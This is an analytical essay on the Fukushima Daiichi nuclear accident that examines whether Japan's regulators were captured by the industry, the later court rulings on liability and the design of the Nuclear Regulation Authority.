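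TEPCO's inquiry had the best access to the company's records but was the least independent. Eight of the company's own people interviewed about 600 employees. They admitted that preparations for tsunamis had been inadequate, but maintained that nobody could have anticipated a wave of this size. They also complained that NISA had not told the company about the American B.5.b measures, and pointed out that TEPCO's safety measures had passed government inspections. Passing those inspections supports TEPCO's defence only if the regulator's approval was credible, so the company had little reason to describe NISA as captured.

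TEPCO appointed seven outside experts to check the work. Their chairman, Genki Yagawa, compared himself to a private tutor without authority and said "we were just hired by TEPCO". He had attended none of the interviews. After public criticism, TEPCO abandoned many of its positions in late 2012 and early 2013 and accepted the other inquiries' findings about its negligence.

The IAEA published a report in 2015, with contributions from about 180 experts from 42 countries. In the foreword, Director General Yukiya Amano blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The companies had accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government had challenged it. He also wrote that too many bodies shared responsibility for safety and that it was not always clear which had authority. The foreword does not accuse the companies of capturing their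 regulators. That accusation would have been awkward for the IAEA, which relies on the cooperation of its member states and whose own reviewers had called NISA "effectively independent" in 2007.

NAIIC alone made capture its main explanation. It was also the only Japanese inquiry to argue that the earthquake might have seriously damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The other three considered this unlikely or ruled it out. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) concede in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that NAIIC based the suggestion on indirect evidence. NAIIC was evidently more willing than the others to draw a bold conclusion from incomplete evidence, which is a good reason to check its claim of capture separately.

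### Testing the claim

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry acted to cause the move. Some of the main episodes from 1992 to 2011 meet these requirements much better than others.

| Episode | What the public interest required | What happened | Whether the industry caused it |
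|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents, 1992 | Plans that covered earthquakes and other outside causes | A voluntary programme for internal faults only | In part: TEPCO had the mention of earthquakes removed |
| Long blackouts, 1993 | A study of blackouts caused by outside events | The guideline stayed the same | Unclear: companies supplied arguments at the secretariat's request |
| Evacuation zones, 2006 | Zones in line with the IAEA's draft | The revision stalled | No sign of it: NISA objected |
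| American B.5.b measures, 2006 to 2011 | Advice to the companies to prepare portable equipment | NISA did not pass the measures on | No sign of it |
| Tsunami backcheck, 2006 to 2011 | An enforced deadline | Years of delay | In part: TEPCO delayed its report and withheld estimates |
| Severe-accident rules, 2010 | Binding rules that covered existing plants | The rules were unfinished in March 2011 | FEPC lobbied for delay, with uncertain effect |

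NAIIC had a reasonable standard for judging the public interest, at least on severe accidents. The IAEA recommended five layers of protection, known as defence in depth. The first three prevent faults, correct them early and stop an accident from damaging the core. The fourth limits the harm if the core is damaged, and the fifth protects people outside the plant. NAIIC learned from witnesses that the NSC had known Japan provided for only the first three layers and had accepted this. The standard existed before the accident, and a critic could dispute it without knowing what happened in March 2011.

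In other cases, there is no standard for judging whether the industry's influence damaged policy. NAIIC accused the power companies of trying to steer research on the health effects of radiation, and the views of experts, towards weaker protection. The economic commentator Nobuo Ikeda objected that NAIIC had never shown that the existing limits were too weak (Ikeda (2012), in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*). Ikeda was not neutral, since he thought the limits were too strict and blamed them for an excessive evacuation, but his objection is logically correct. The companies' attempt was improper if it happened as NAIIC described, but nobody can show that it damaged public policy without first establishing what the policy should have been.

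The second requirement, a shift towards what the industry wanted, is easiest to see in the new demands on existing plants, which the regulators repeatedly left voluntary or unfinished. But NISA kept a TEPCO reactor shut for a year after the faked leak test, and all 17 of the company's reactors were out of service in April 2003. A fully captured agency would hardly have done this. NISA could be strict with a company caught lying in public, but it was much weaker at imposing costly improvements on one that had broken no rule.

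The earthquake rules show the same pattern. NAIIC cited "the neutering of revisions" to the 2006 guideline as an example of capture, but the revised guideline was much more demanding than the old assumptions. The builders of Fukushima Daiichi had used a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, while TEPCO's 2008 interim report on Unit 5 assumed 600 gal. NISA accepted that report although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment. TEPCO had made none of the necessary reinforcements to Units 1 to 3 by the day of the accident. If the companies won something in 2006, it helped them most when the guideline was enforced.

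Several of NAIIC's examples fail the third requirement. No inquiry traced the stalled evacuation zones or the silence about B.5.b to a company. The blackout composition shows dependence on the companies, but the secretariat asked for it. TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate is a different kind of case, because NISA did not see it until four days before the earthquake. Hiding evidence from a regulator is deception, which works on independent agencies too. NISA's response to the 2009 estimate for the Jogan tsunami is the stronger sign of its weakness, because the agency had that estimate and did almost nothing with it, apparently without any lobbying.

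This leaves the rules on severe accidents. In 1992 TEPCO got a change it wanted in a government text, and it later benefited from a programme that ignored earthquakes. Even here the company was not the only cause, since officials also doubted that the available methods could deal with earthquakes. In 2010 FEPC tried to delay a binding rule, for reasons that NAIIC documented, but NISA was already moving slowly.

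This evidence makes a fairly strong case that the regulators were captured in what they required existing plants to do to prepare for severe accidents. Capture is also plausible in the earthquake and tsunami backcheck, but the case for it in emergency planning is weak. NAIIC's general claim that the regulator and the regulated had changed places goes further than these episodes support. Carpenter and Moss would probably call this partial capture, though people who lived near the plant might reasonably find no comfort in the distinction.

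### "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa offered a different explanation in his preface to the English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to obedience, reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. He added that if other Japanese people had been in charge, "the result may well have been the same".

The words "Made in Japan" do not appear in the Japanese preface, and journalists questioned Kurokawa about this at a press conference. In the Japanese preface, he traced the accident to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business leaders pursued nuclear power as a shared national policy. He mentioned almost fifty years of one-party rule, the hiring of graduates in yearly groups, promotion by seniority and lifetime employment. He wrote that people who rose through a single organisation came to believe their most important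 duties were to follow precedent and protect that organisation.

Ikeda accepted that the regulators had been captured and that TEPCO had been grossly negligent, but he thought the appeal to culture was a serious mistake. He pointed out that regulatory capture is a concept from economics, and that power companies in the United States lobby and sue their regulator far more aggressively than Japanese ones do. If the cause lay in the Japanese character, people elsewhere could conclude that their own reactors were safe. *Lessons From Fukushima* leaves the preface out of its comparison, on the grounds that a chairman's message did not necessarily represent the whole commission.

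Kurokawa maintained the argument. He and Ninomiya contend that legal changes alone cannot explain or cure capture, because the habits of Japanese institutions made it possible. They want organisations to become more diverse and their members to accept an "obligation to dissent".

Parts of the record fit this cultural explanation. One person involved in the thirty-minute blackout rule said it had never seemed suspicious, partly because respected seniors had written it. TEPCO's civil engineers thought their managers were wrong in 2008 and went along with them. NISA's examiners did not tell their superiors about the Jogan estimate in 2009. But the engineers had argued for protection before they gave in, and another Japanese power company finished waterproofing its buildings in 2009. Both companies shared the same national culture, so it cannot explain why TEPCO waited when the other company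 acted.

The Japanese preface is more useful because it describes working conditions that people can change. An employee in any country who expects to spend forty years at one company has a strong reason not to embarrass a superior, but this does not explain why the superiors preferred delay.

### A policy that both sides served

Perhaps nobody needed to capture the regulators, because the government itself wanted the reactors to run. On this view, the companies and the regulators were partners in a national project, and lobbying had little effect on what officials already wanted.

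This explanation fits emergency planning better than capture does. In 2006 NISA tried to stop the new evacuation zones because it feared they would alarm the public, and the NSC worried about the government's plan to burn plutonium fuel. The explanation also fits NISA's requests for companies to supply friendly audiences at public meetings.

This explanation works less well where a company wanted something that national policy did not require. Japan's energy supply did not depend on whether the 1992 request mentioned earthquakes, or on whether TEPCO sealed a few doors against flooding. A minister who cared only about the long-term future of nuclear power should have wanted those doors sealed, because a major accident could end public support for the programme. TEPCO had a more immediate interest in avoiding costs, shutdowns and lawsuits.

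The Japanese report treats the national policy as the source of TEPCO's influence, so the two explanations may both be true. The policy made officials receptive, and the companies used this for their own purposes. But the policy also makes the third part of the test harder to pass. If officials would have chosen delay without being asked, the lobbying may have changed only the details.

### Honest mistakes

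The managers and officials may also simply have been wrong. Muto and Yoshida told investigators that they had not believed a large tsunami would come, the government's disaster council had left one out of its plans, and some of NISA's examiners saw no urgent danger. An investigator who knows the height of the wave can easily pick out the documents that predicted it and forget how uncertain they looked at the time. NAIIC did not guard enough against this hindsight when it called all the direct causes of the accident "foreseeable".

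Some warnings came before the accident, though, so hindsight doesn't explain everything. The private commission found that in 2006 a TEPCO department presented a simulation of a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for, and that senior managers dismissed it as "academic". That year's flooding study also showed TEPCO and NISA how unprotected the plant was.

Most of the known mistakes also saved the companies money or trouble. If the managers and officials had erred at random, some of their mistakes should have led to needless spending on safety. NAIIC found that when TEPCO's management met to discuss risk, its list of risks included lower operating rates and a loss of public trust, but never a severe accident. TEPCO explained that a department at the plant handled nuclear safety. This may well have been true, but it meant that senior managers regularly discussed how a safety problem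 might hurt the company without discussing how it might harm the public.

People in such a position can be sincere. Kwak's idea of cultural capture probably describes several NISA officials, although it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Sincerity is hard to test afterwards, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from the people who stand to benefit.

### Too little legal power

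Kurokawa and Ninomiya themselves also point out that neither the regulators nor the government had ever created a legal basis for backfitting, so NISA had no general power to order it. This is consistent with the fact that measures against severe accidents were voluntary and that TEPCO could miss the backcheck deadline without penalty. Even an honest and expert agency might have struggled under the same law.

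But NISA had other ways to put pressure on a company that didn't require a new law. It could have asked TEPCO for a new date for the overdue backcheck report and published the answer, put its 2006 tsunami warning in writing instead of giving it orally, or asked the company to show its calculations to an expert panel.

The law itself was the result of choices. Since 1992, officials had not adopted binding rules on severe accidents because they feared lawsuits, and FEPC lobbied against backfitting in 2010. In June 2012, only fifteen months after the accident, the Diet passed amendments that introduced backfitting.

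## 2013 to 2025: What the courts decided about blame and preventability

Under Article 40 of the Electricity Business Act, METI's minister could order a power company to alter or stop using a plant that no longer met the ministry's technical standards. Those standards required protection wherever a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor. The minister never gave TEPCO such an order for Fukushima Daiichi. According to Xinhua (2026), more than 12,000 people sued TEPCO and the state in dozens of lawsuits after the accident. Judges had to decide whether an order would have made any difference.

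This hardly mattered for TEPCO's liability. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, so the many judgments against the company do not show that it was negligent. The state has to pay only if its officials acted unlawfully and the harm would not have happened otherwise.

### The Supreme Court and the seawall

In September 2020 the Sendai High Court found the state liable. It held that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the level of the site, and that he should have acted by the end of 2006. The court presumed that the protective measures the residents proposed would have worked, because the proposals were fairly specific and the state had not shown that they would have failed.

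The Supreme Court of Japan overturned this judgment on 17 June 2022, by three votes to one. It ruled on four suits together, with about 3,700 plaintiffs. In its *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022), the majority considered what would have happened if the minister had acted on the 2002 trench assessment, without deciding whether he should have.

Japanese plants relied on keeping the ground around the reactors dry, so the majority thought that TEPCO, if ordered to act, would have built a seawall designed for its 2008 tsunami estimate. In that estimate, the sea rose above the 10-metre ground on the south-east side but not on the east, and the water near the main buildings was at most about 2.6 metres deep. The real tsunami came over both sides and reached a depth of about 5.5 metres. A wall built for the estimate would mainly have protected the south-east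 side, and enough water would probably have got past it to flood the emergency power supply.

The government's chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, took this to mean that the state's failure to use its powers was "not illegal", according to JAIF, an industry body. That went further than the judgment, which left the question of illegality open because the claim had already failed on causation.

The calculation about the wall is reasonable, but the assumption that TEPCO would have built only a wall is much weaker, because it is based on the industry's habits before 2011 rather than on what a firm regulator could have obtained. If the companies had helped keep those habits undemanding, this test would turn the result of their influence into evidence that better regulation would have been useless.

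Justice Mamoru Miura made a similar point in his dissent. He noted that no law or guideline had told companies to rely on a seawall alone. The estimate was five times the original design height, so the plant had been running on a false assumption for over thirty years, and he thought this called for more than one layer of protection. A wall would also have taken years to build, so he said TEPCO should have made the emergency power equipment rooms watertight in the meantime, and the minister should have considered a temporary shutdown. Miura would have required the order by about July 2003, more than seven and a half years before the accident.

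He also rejected the state's argument that Article 40 gave the minister no power over a plant's basic design. If Miura was right, the lack of a general backfitting law is a weaker excuse for NISA than it seems, because the minister could already compel TEPCO to act. The majority did not decide this question either.

By his account, NISA asked TEPCO about the new trench assessment in August 2002, and TEPCO replied that tsunami earthquakes happened only in special places. NISA told TEPCO to find out why the government's experts disagreed. TEPCO then consulted one member of the expert group, who had objected to its conclusion, and told NISA that it would deal with the matter through research on probabilities. NISA accepted this without checking the science itself.

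Two of the majority justices wrote separately. One of them, Hiroyuki Kanno, found both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow", but compared the case to a hospital accident that some device might have prevented. He reasoned that a court could not blame the hospital if no medical standard called for the device and other hospitals did not use it.

Koichi Kusano applied a test more generous to the residents, asking whether the unprotected plant would have melted down in the smaller earthquake that the 2002 assessment described. He concluded that it probably would not. Weaker shaking would have left the grid connected, and little water would have reached Units 1 and 2. Unit 3 was drawing power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work, and Unit 4's fuel was out of the reactor. Kusano wrote that he was "filled with horror" at how much of this was chance, and conceded that such reliance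 on luck could be strong evidence that the state had neglected its duty.

Later courts have followed the majority. The Tokyo High Court held in January 2024 that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to a Ministry of Justice summary. The education ministry's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) shows that this ruling and seven other high court judgments, in suits with about 1,900 plaintiffs, became final on 22 January 2026. None of them held the state liable. In August 2026, 176 evacuees in Hokkaido dropped their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, which apologised, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). On 2 September the Osaka District Court awarded some of 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen from TEPCO and nothing from the state, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal.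 TEPCO lost another case in October, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

### The criminal case

Public prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone at TEPCO, citing insufficient evidence. A citizens' review panel twice voted to override them. In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers indicted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, for professional negligence causing death and injury. The dead included 44 patients of a hospital in Futaba, whom rescuers had moved in terrible conditions.

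Much of the testimony about TEPCO's 2008 meetings came out at the trial. The lawyers argued that the three men knew a tsunami above 10 metres could cut off the plant's power. The defendants replied that the studies were uncertain and that they had trusted the staff responsible for nuclear safety.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. It considered that only a shutdown would certainly have prevented the accident, so it asked whether the warnings had been strong enough to oblige the defendants to stop the reactors. It doubted that the 2002 assessment was "objectively reliable", as quoted in *News Watch*, the bulletin of the anti-nuclear group CNIC. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him, and the Supreme Court rejected the final appeal on 5 March 2025. The other two acquittals became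 final the following week (The Japan Times, 2025), and nobody has been held criminally responsible for the accident.

The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda argues in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) that the acquittals were to be expected, given how Japanese courts had long treated negligence. They are therefore weak evidence about whether TEPCO's decisions were good, since a manager can choose badly without committing a crime.

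### The shareholders' suit

In March 2012 TEPCO shareholders sued the company's former directors on its behalf, alleging that they had harmed the company by neglecting tsunami protection. The shareholders initially sought 22 trillion yen, to be paid to TEPCO.

Judges from the Tokyo District Court visited the plant in October 2021, the first judges to do so in any of the Fukushima cases. On 13 July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court cleared the state, they ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay 13.321 trillion yen. They cleared a fifth defendant, Akio Komori. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports that the court found the four had known of the danger and failed in their duty, and that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster.

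The court also pointed out that some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi and at other companies' plants were already watertight, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). This is a serious problem for Kanno's comparison with the hospital, because some other companies' plants already had the equivalent of the device.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It held that the directors could not have foreseen the tsunami and that the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that demanded immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*. The court also considered how a shutdown would have affected electricity supply and prices, according to CNIC. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Unless the appeal succeeds,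 the four men or their heirs owe TEPCO nothing.

Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. A rough calculation helps here. Take the 13.3 trillion yen award as the company's loss and one in 10,000 as the yearly chance of a wave above the main site:

13.3 trillion × 0.0001 = about 1.3 billion yen a year

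Waterproofing that cost a few billion yen would have paid for itself in a few years, if it worked. A seawall costing tens of billions would have been harder to justify on these figures. With TEPCO's 2004 estimate of about one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss falls to roughly 130 million yen a year, which would still justify the cheapest measures. Nobody at TEPCO had the 13.3 trillion yen figure in 2008, and it leaves out much of what the evacuees lost.

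### Why the verdicts do not settle whether there was capture

The courts answered different questions. The criminal court had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that particular people could have foreseen the disaster and had a duty to prevent it. The shareholders had to show that directors had breached their duty to the company and caused its losses. In the suits against the state, the residents had to show that an order would have prevented the harm. Japanese civil courts usually require a "high probability" for such facts, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" used in English and American civil courts.

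No verdict depended on whether the industry had influenced the regulator. A regulator could be liable for poor judgment even without industry influence, and capture would not make it liable if the tsunami would have overtopped any seawall it ordered. The courts were also ruling on the tsunami and did not examine the 1992 request on severe accidents, where the evidence of capture is strongest.

The rulings weaken one part of the case against the regulators. Judges who spent years on the evidence disagreed over how seriously to take the 2002 assessment, so officials could have doubted it in good faith. But Miura's account of August 2002, which the majority did not contradict, shows that NISA let the company examine the assessment instead of carefully examining it itself.

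### Four measures compared

The majority's reasoning about the seawall leaves open whether something else would have worked.

| Measure | Could a regulator have demanded it before 2011? | Ready by March 2011? | Likely effect against the actual tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawall designed for the 2008 estimate | Yes, this was the usual approach | Only if ordered by about the end of 2006 | Less water on the site, but probably still a serious flood |
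| Watertight doors and rooms | Disputed: some plants had them, but no rule required them | Yes, probably even if ordered in 2008 | Good chance of saving some of the power supply |
| Generators and power panels on higher ground | Yes, to stop one flood disabling them all, though no rule required it | Probably, if ordered by 2006 | Power very likely, but not the seawater pumps |
| Portable pumps, batteries and power trucks | Yes, once NISA knew of the American measures | Yes | Fair chance at Units 2 and 3, poor at Unit 1 |

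The tsunami would have put more pressure on watertight doors than the estimate implied. Still water presses on the foot of a door with about 2.6 tonnes per square metre at a depth of 2.6 metres and about 5.5 tonnes at 5.5 metres, and the moving wave would have added to that. Doors with a small safety margin might have burst. But Miura pointed out that the estimated depth near one building with emergency power equipment was already close to 5 metres, and that the walls and pillars of the main buildings survived the real wave without serious damage. The water got in through entrances and other openings. Keeping out even some of it would have helped, because the reactors did not need every generator.

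The shareholders argued for an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025), and the plant provides good evidence for this. Unit 6's surviving generator stood on the 13-metre ground and was cooled by air, so it could run without the seawater pumps. It also supplied Unit 5, and neither reactor melted down, though both were much easier to cool because they had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake. Units 2 and 4 also had air-cooled generators above the flood, but their power panels were in a basement and flooded. Moving generators uphill would have achieved little unless TEPCO had moved the panels too.

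Whether portable equipment of the kind the American B.5.b order required could have helped depended on how quickly crews could connect it. Unit 1's fuel began to overheat within hours, so crews would have needed pumps and batteries already on site and practice connecting them in the dark. Unit 3's battery kept its cooling running for about 35 hours, and Unit 2's cooling lasted nearly three days. Power trucks reached the plant, but workers struggled to find panels that still worked. On 12 March they had just connected a truck at Unit 2 when the explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable.

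A regulator that demanded only a higher seawall would therefore probably have failed to prevent the meltdowns. It would have had a good chance of preventing at least some of them by also asking how TEPCO would cool the reactors if water came over the wall.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Two other nuclear plants on the same coast survived the tsunami without fuel damage. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant is north of Fukushima and was closer to the earthquake. The wave there was about 13 metres high. Tohoku Electric had built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea, although it then expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres. The earthquake lowered the land by about a metre, which left the main site less than a metre above the water. Seawater still entered Unit 2 through an opening connected to the sea and disabled two of its three emergency generators, but one of the plant's five outside power lines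 kept working.

Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, lost all outside power. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, had begun raising the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The wave reached only about 5.4 metres, but workers had not finished sealing one section of the wall, so water got in and stopped a pump that cooled one of the three generators. The other two kept running. With the old wall, the plant would probably have lost all three.

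Tokai Daini is better evidence than Onagawa of what a timely improvement could do, because Tohoku Electric chose Onagawa's height decades before TEPCO received its warnings. Japan Atomic Power had also waterproofed Tokai Daini's buildings by 2009. But the water never reached those buildings, so the plant's experience doesn't show whether watertight doors would have held against the far worse flood at Fukushima Daiichi. The two companies also had different information, since Ibaraki's estimate gave Japan Atomic Power a reason to build and Fukushima Prefecture's study did not give TEPCO one.

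The comparison also cannot show what a firmer regulator would have achieved, because NISA oversaw all three plants under the same rules. NISA had not ordered Tohoku Electric to build its plant on high ground or Japan Atomic Power to raise its wall.

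## 2012 to 2021: How the new regulator was made more independent

On 20 June 2012, fifteen days before NAIIC submitted its report, the Diet passed the law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The new regulator matches many of NAIIC's recommendations, but its design came from bargaining between political parties earlier that year. According to the official outline of the bill, the law required the government to review the arrangement within three years and take NAIIC's report into account.

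### A commission that no minister supervises

In January 2012 the cabinet proposed a regulator under the Environment Ministry, which would have taken nuclear safety away from METI but left it under a minister. The Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito, then in opposition, rewrote the draft to create an "Article 3" commission, named after an article in the law on government organisation, as Sawada (2012) describes in *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted*. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report* explains that such a commission uses its powers without supervision from the minister it is attached to. The government withdrew its own bill, and the upper house passed the replacement by 206 votes to 28, according to Dalton (2012) in *Japan Approves Bill To Establish New Regulator*.

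The Liberal Democrats wanted the stronger regulator even though they had promoted nuclear power for decades. One likely reason is that they had attacked Prime Minister Kan for interfering during the accident, and an Article 3 commission is protected from prime ministers as well as from METI.

The founding act (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) provides for a chairman and four commissioners. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Two of the first commissioners served for two years and two for three, so that all five members would not leave together. Some grounds, such as a prison sentence, require dismissal. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss a member only for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, and only with both houses' consent. The prime minister therefore cannot dismiss a member for disagreeing over energy policy. But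 members can be reappointed, so anyone who wants a second term has a reason to avoid annoying the government.

The first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, and the commissioners took office on 19 September 2012, when the Diet was not sitting. They worked for almost five months before the Diet approved their appointments. One of the commissioners, Kenzo Oshima, had been a member of NAIIC.

The act bars anyone who works for a nuclear company or industry body from serving, but does not mention former employees. On 3 July 2012, the government added a rule excluding people who had held such jobs in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. A later government could drop this rule without asking the Diet to change the law.

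The NRA's ethics code bars commissioners from accepting donations from nuclear companies while in office. They must also disclose donations from the three years before their appointment and any jobs their students have taken with nuclear companies. Outside experts who review a particular plant must not have been executives of its owner in the previous three years, or have personally earned 500,000 yen or more from it in a year. The limit on personal earnings would not have excluded the NSC reviewers whose laboratories received donations, although they would probably have had to disclose the money.

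These rules restrict whom a prime minister can choose, but still leave wide discretion. When Satoru Tanaka joined the commission in 2014, commentators worried about his links to the industry. World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* quotes one newspaper's warning that the NRA did not need a "yes man". Another newspaper welcomed the change as a step towards more scientific reviews.

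### Decisions in public

NISA had kept no records of its 2006 tsunami instructions to the companies. The NRA decided at its first meeting to publish its minutes and papers and to broadcast its meetings live whenever possible. By the end of March 2013 it had held 35 meetings and made 200 decisions. It also publishes summaries of its staff's interviews with the companies it regulates, including the names of those present.

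An official broke this policy within four months. On 22 January 2013 a director-general met a nuclear company alone and handed over an unpublished draft report due to go to a meeting of experts. The NRA gave the official a written warning and decided that at least two staff must attend every interview with a company. It also began to publish the interview schedule in advance. Having a second person present makes a private favour harder to arrange, though a telephone call would still leave little trace.

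### How the no-return rule came to cover everyone

Most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA, and many had begun their careers in METI. The government originally planned to stop only the most senior from returning to METI. *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* (Sekine, February 2012) reported that the no-return rule would apply to seven posts in an agency of 485 people. METI had 354 employees on loan to NISA, enough to fill 73 per cent of the new agency.

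The government apparently feared that officials would refuse to join if they could never return to their ministries. Nuclear work had become unattractive, and the agency expected to recruit only twelve people of its own in its first year. The concern was reasonable, but under the plan the other 478 officials could have been considering their next job at METI while inspecting the industry it favoured. When the Financial Services Agency separated from the Finance Ministry in 1998, a similar rule barred its senior officials from returning, but one of them did so in 2009.

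During the Diet debate, the Liberal Democrats, Komeito and the Communists demanded that the rule cover all staff, and the governing Democratic Party gave in. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, recounted this in a July 2026 editorial opposing proposals to loosen the rule.

The final version forbids transferring NRA staff to any government body that promotes nuclear power. For the first five years, it allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons connected with an official's motivation or aptitude. In a resolution accompanying the act, legislators asked the government to follow the rule as far as possible during those years too. The official who leaked the draft report was nevertheless transferred as a punishment to the education ministry, which shared responsibility for the state's nuclear research agency.

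The rule addresses the incentives Stigler described, because an NRA official has no future career at METI to protect. It does less about shared assumptions, since officials can still come from METI and bring the outlook they acquired there. It may also worsen a shortage of expertise if good engineers avoid a job that closes off other careers.

The quickest way for the NRA to gain engineers was to absorb JNES, NISA's technical support body. In October 2013 the government drew up a bill to dissolve JNES, and the merger took effect on 1 March 2014. The NRA became directly responsible for the work of JNES's staff, whose organisation had once copied an inspection manual from a fuel manufacturer. The merger brought more knowledge into the regulator, but these engineers still needed training to challenge a company's figures.

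### NAIIC's criteria and what the Diet left out

In July 2012 the National Diet of Japan's commission listed five criteria for the new regulator. The table compares them with the 2012 law and the NRA's early rules.

| NAIIC's criterion | What NAIIC wanted | What Japan adopted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Freedom from promoting bodies, operators and politics | An Article 3 commission outside METI, with protection against dismissal | The prime minister still chooses the candidates |
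| Transparent | Records of all dealings with operators, promoting bodies and politicians; final selection of commissioners by the Diet after outside advice | Public meetings, published minutes and summaries of interviews with companies | The rule on interviews did not cover ministries or politicians; the Diet only approves or rejects the prime minister's choice |
| Professional | Staff of international standard, foreign exchanges, expert advisers and a no-return rule without exceptions | New training, three foreign advisers, the merger with JNES and a no-return rule for all staff | The rule had exceptions for five years |
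| Consolidated | One organisation for the main functions, especially in an emergency | The NRA took over reactor safety, nuclear security, safeguards and radiation monitoring | The Cabinet Office and local governments kept much of the work on evacuation |
| Proactive | Constant updating and reform under the Diet's supervision | Backfitting to new standards and a yearly report to the Diet | No permanent Diet committee to supervise the reforms |

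One of the three foreign advisers was André-Claude Lacoste, who had led the IAEA's review of NISA in 2007.

The gap in the interview rule may be serious, because an official could discuss a policy with METI without creating the public record that a meeting with TEPCO required.

NAIIC also wanted a permanent Diet committee, with its own independent experts, to question the regulators and check whether they carried out reforms. The lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues in January 2013. Critics called it long overdue and doubted that its largely pro-nuclear members would provide effective oversight, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Criticism, doubts greet new Diet panel on nuclear issues*. The committee gave legislators a place to question the NRA's chairman, and it later heard evidence from Kurokawa, as JAIF reports. But a special committee of one house has a weaker position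 than the permanent body NAIIC proposed.

The Diet did not create the other body NAIIC asked for, its own agency with the right to investigate power companies on site. The cabinet has to report to the Diet each year on what it has done about NAIIC's recommendations. In its summary for financial year 2020, the cabinet notes that the proposals on Diet oversight were addressed to the Diet itself. Nobody had a similar duty to check the Diet's progress on those proposals each year.

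### Binding powers over existing plants

The Diet also rewrote the reactor law. One aim of the old law was to ensure that the use of nuclear fuel and reactors went ahead as planned, and regulators had to consider this when they judged an application. The new version drops that aim and requires regulation to take into account large natural disasters and terrorism.

The NRA's most important new power is backfitting. If a licensed reactor does not meet standards based on the latest knowledge, the NRA can order the owner to stop using it, alter it or repair it. Under the new law, a regulator could have closed Fukushima Daiichi until TEPCO had finished its overdue backcheck and the resulting work.

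The law also required companies to prepare for severe accidents, which the NSC had left up to them twenty years earlier. The detailed standards took effect in July 2013. Plants now need batteries that can run essential equipment for 24 hours, along with permanent and portable back-up power supplies. The old guideline had required plants to withstand a blackout of only thirty minutes.

Companies had a five-year grace period for some of the new equipment, which critics called a loophole, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2013). Hiromitsu Ino, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, complained that the regulators had rushed the standards before learning all the lessons of the accident. NRA officials denied any outside influence.

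A good test of the NRA came in April 2019, when several companies warned that they would be late in building back-up facilities against terrorist attacks. The NRA had given them a grace period of five years from the approval of their construction plans, and it refused to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric shut down Unit 1 of its Sendai plant in March 2020 because it had not finished the work. Although the government wanted reactors running, the NRA had imposed a costly improvement on a company that had deceived nobody, which NISA had rarely done.

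The 2012 law also limited a reactor's operating life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20 years if the NRA finds that it is still safe. Japan previously had no legal limit, and one of the reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi was about 40 years old. Officials promised that extensions would be rare, but critics saw another loophole (Insurance Journal, 2012). Eco-Business' *Japan to get new atomic regulatory body within three months* reports that the final deal between the parties let the new commission revise the limit. In 2023, the Diet changed how the years are counted.

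In April 2013 the NRA agreed on a safety goal, something the NSC had discussed since 2001 without reaching a conclusion. An accident that releases more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of the release at Fukushima, should happen less than once in a million years of operation at any reactor. For 50 reactors, the chance of such an accident in a given year would be at most:

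50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005

The goal of one accident in 20,000 years is much stricter than the tsunami risk TEPCO had accepted at Fukushima Daiichi, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the calculations behind it.

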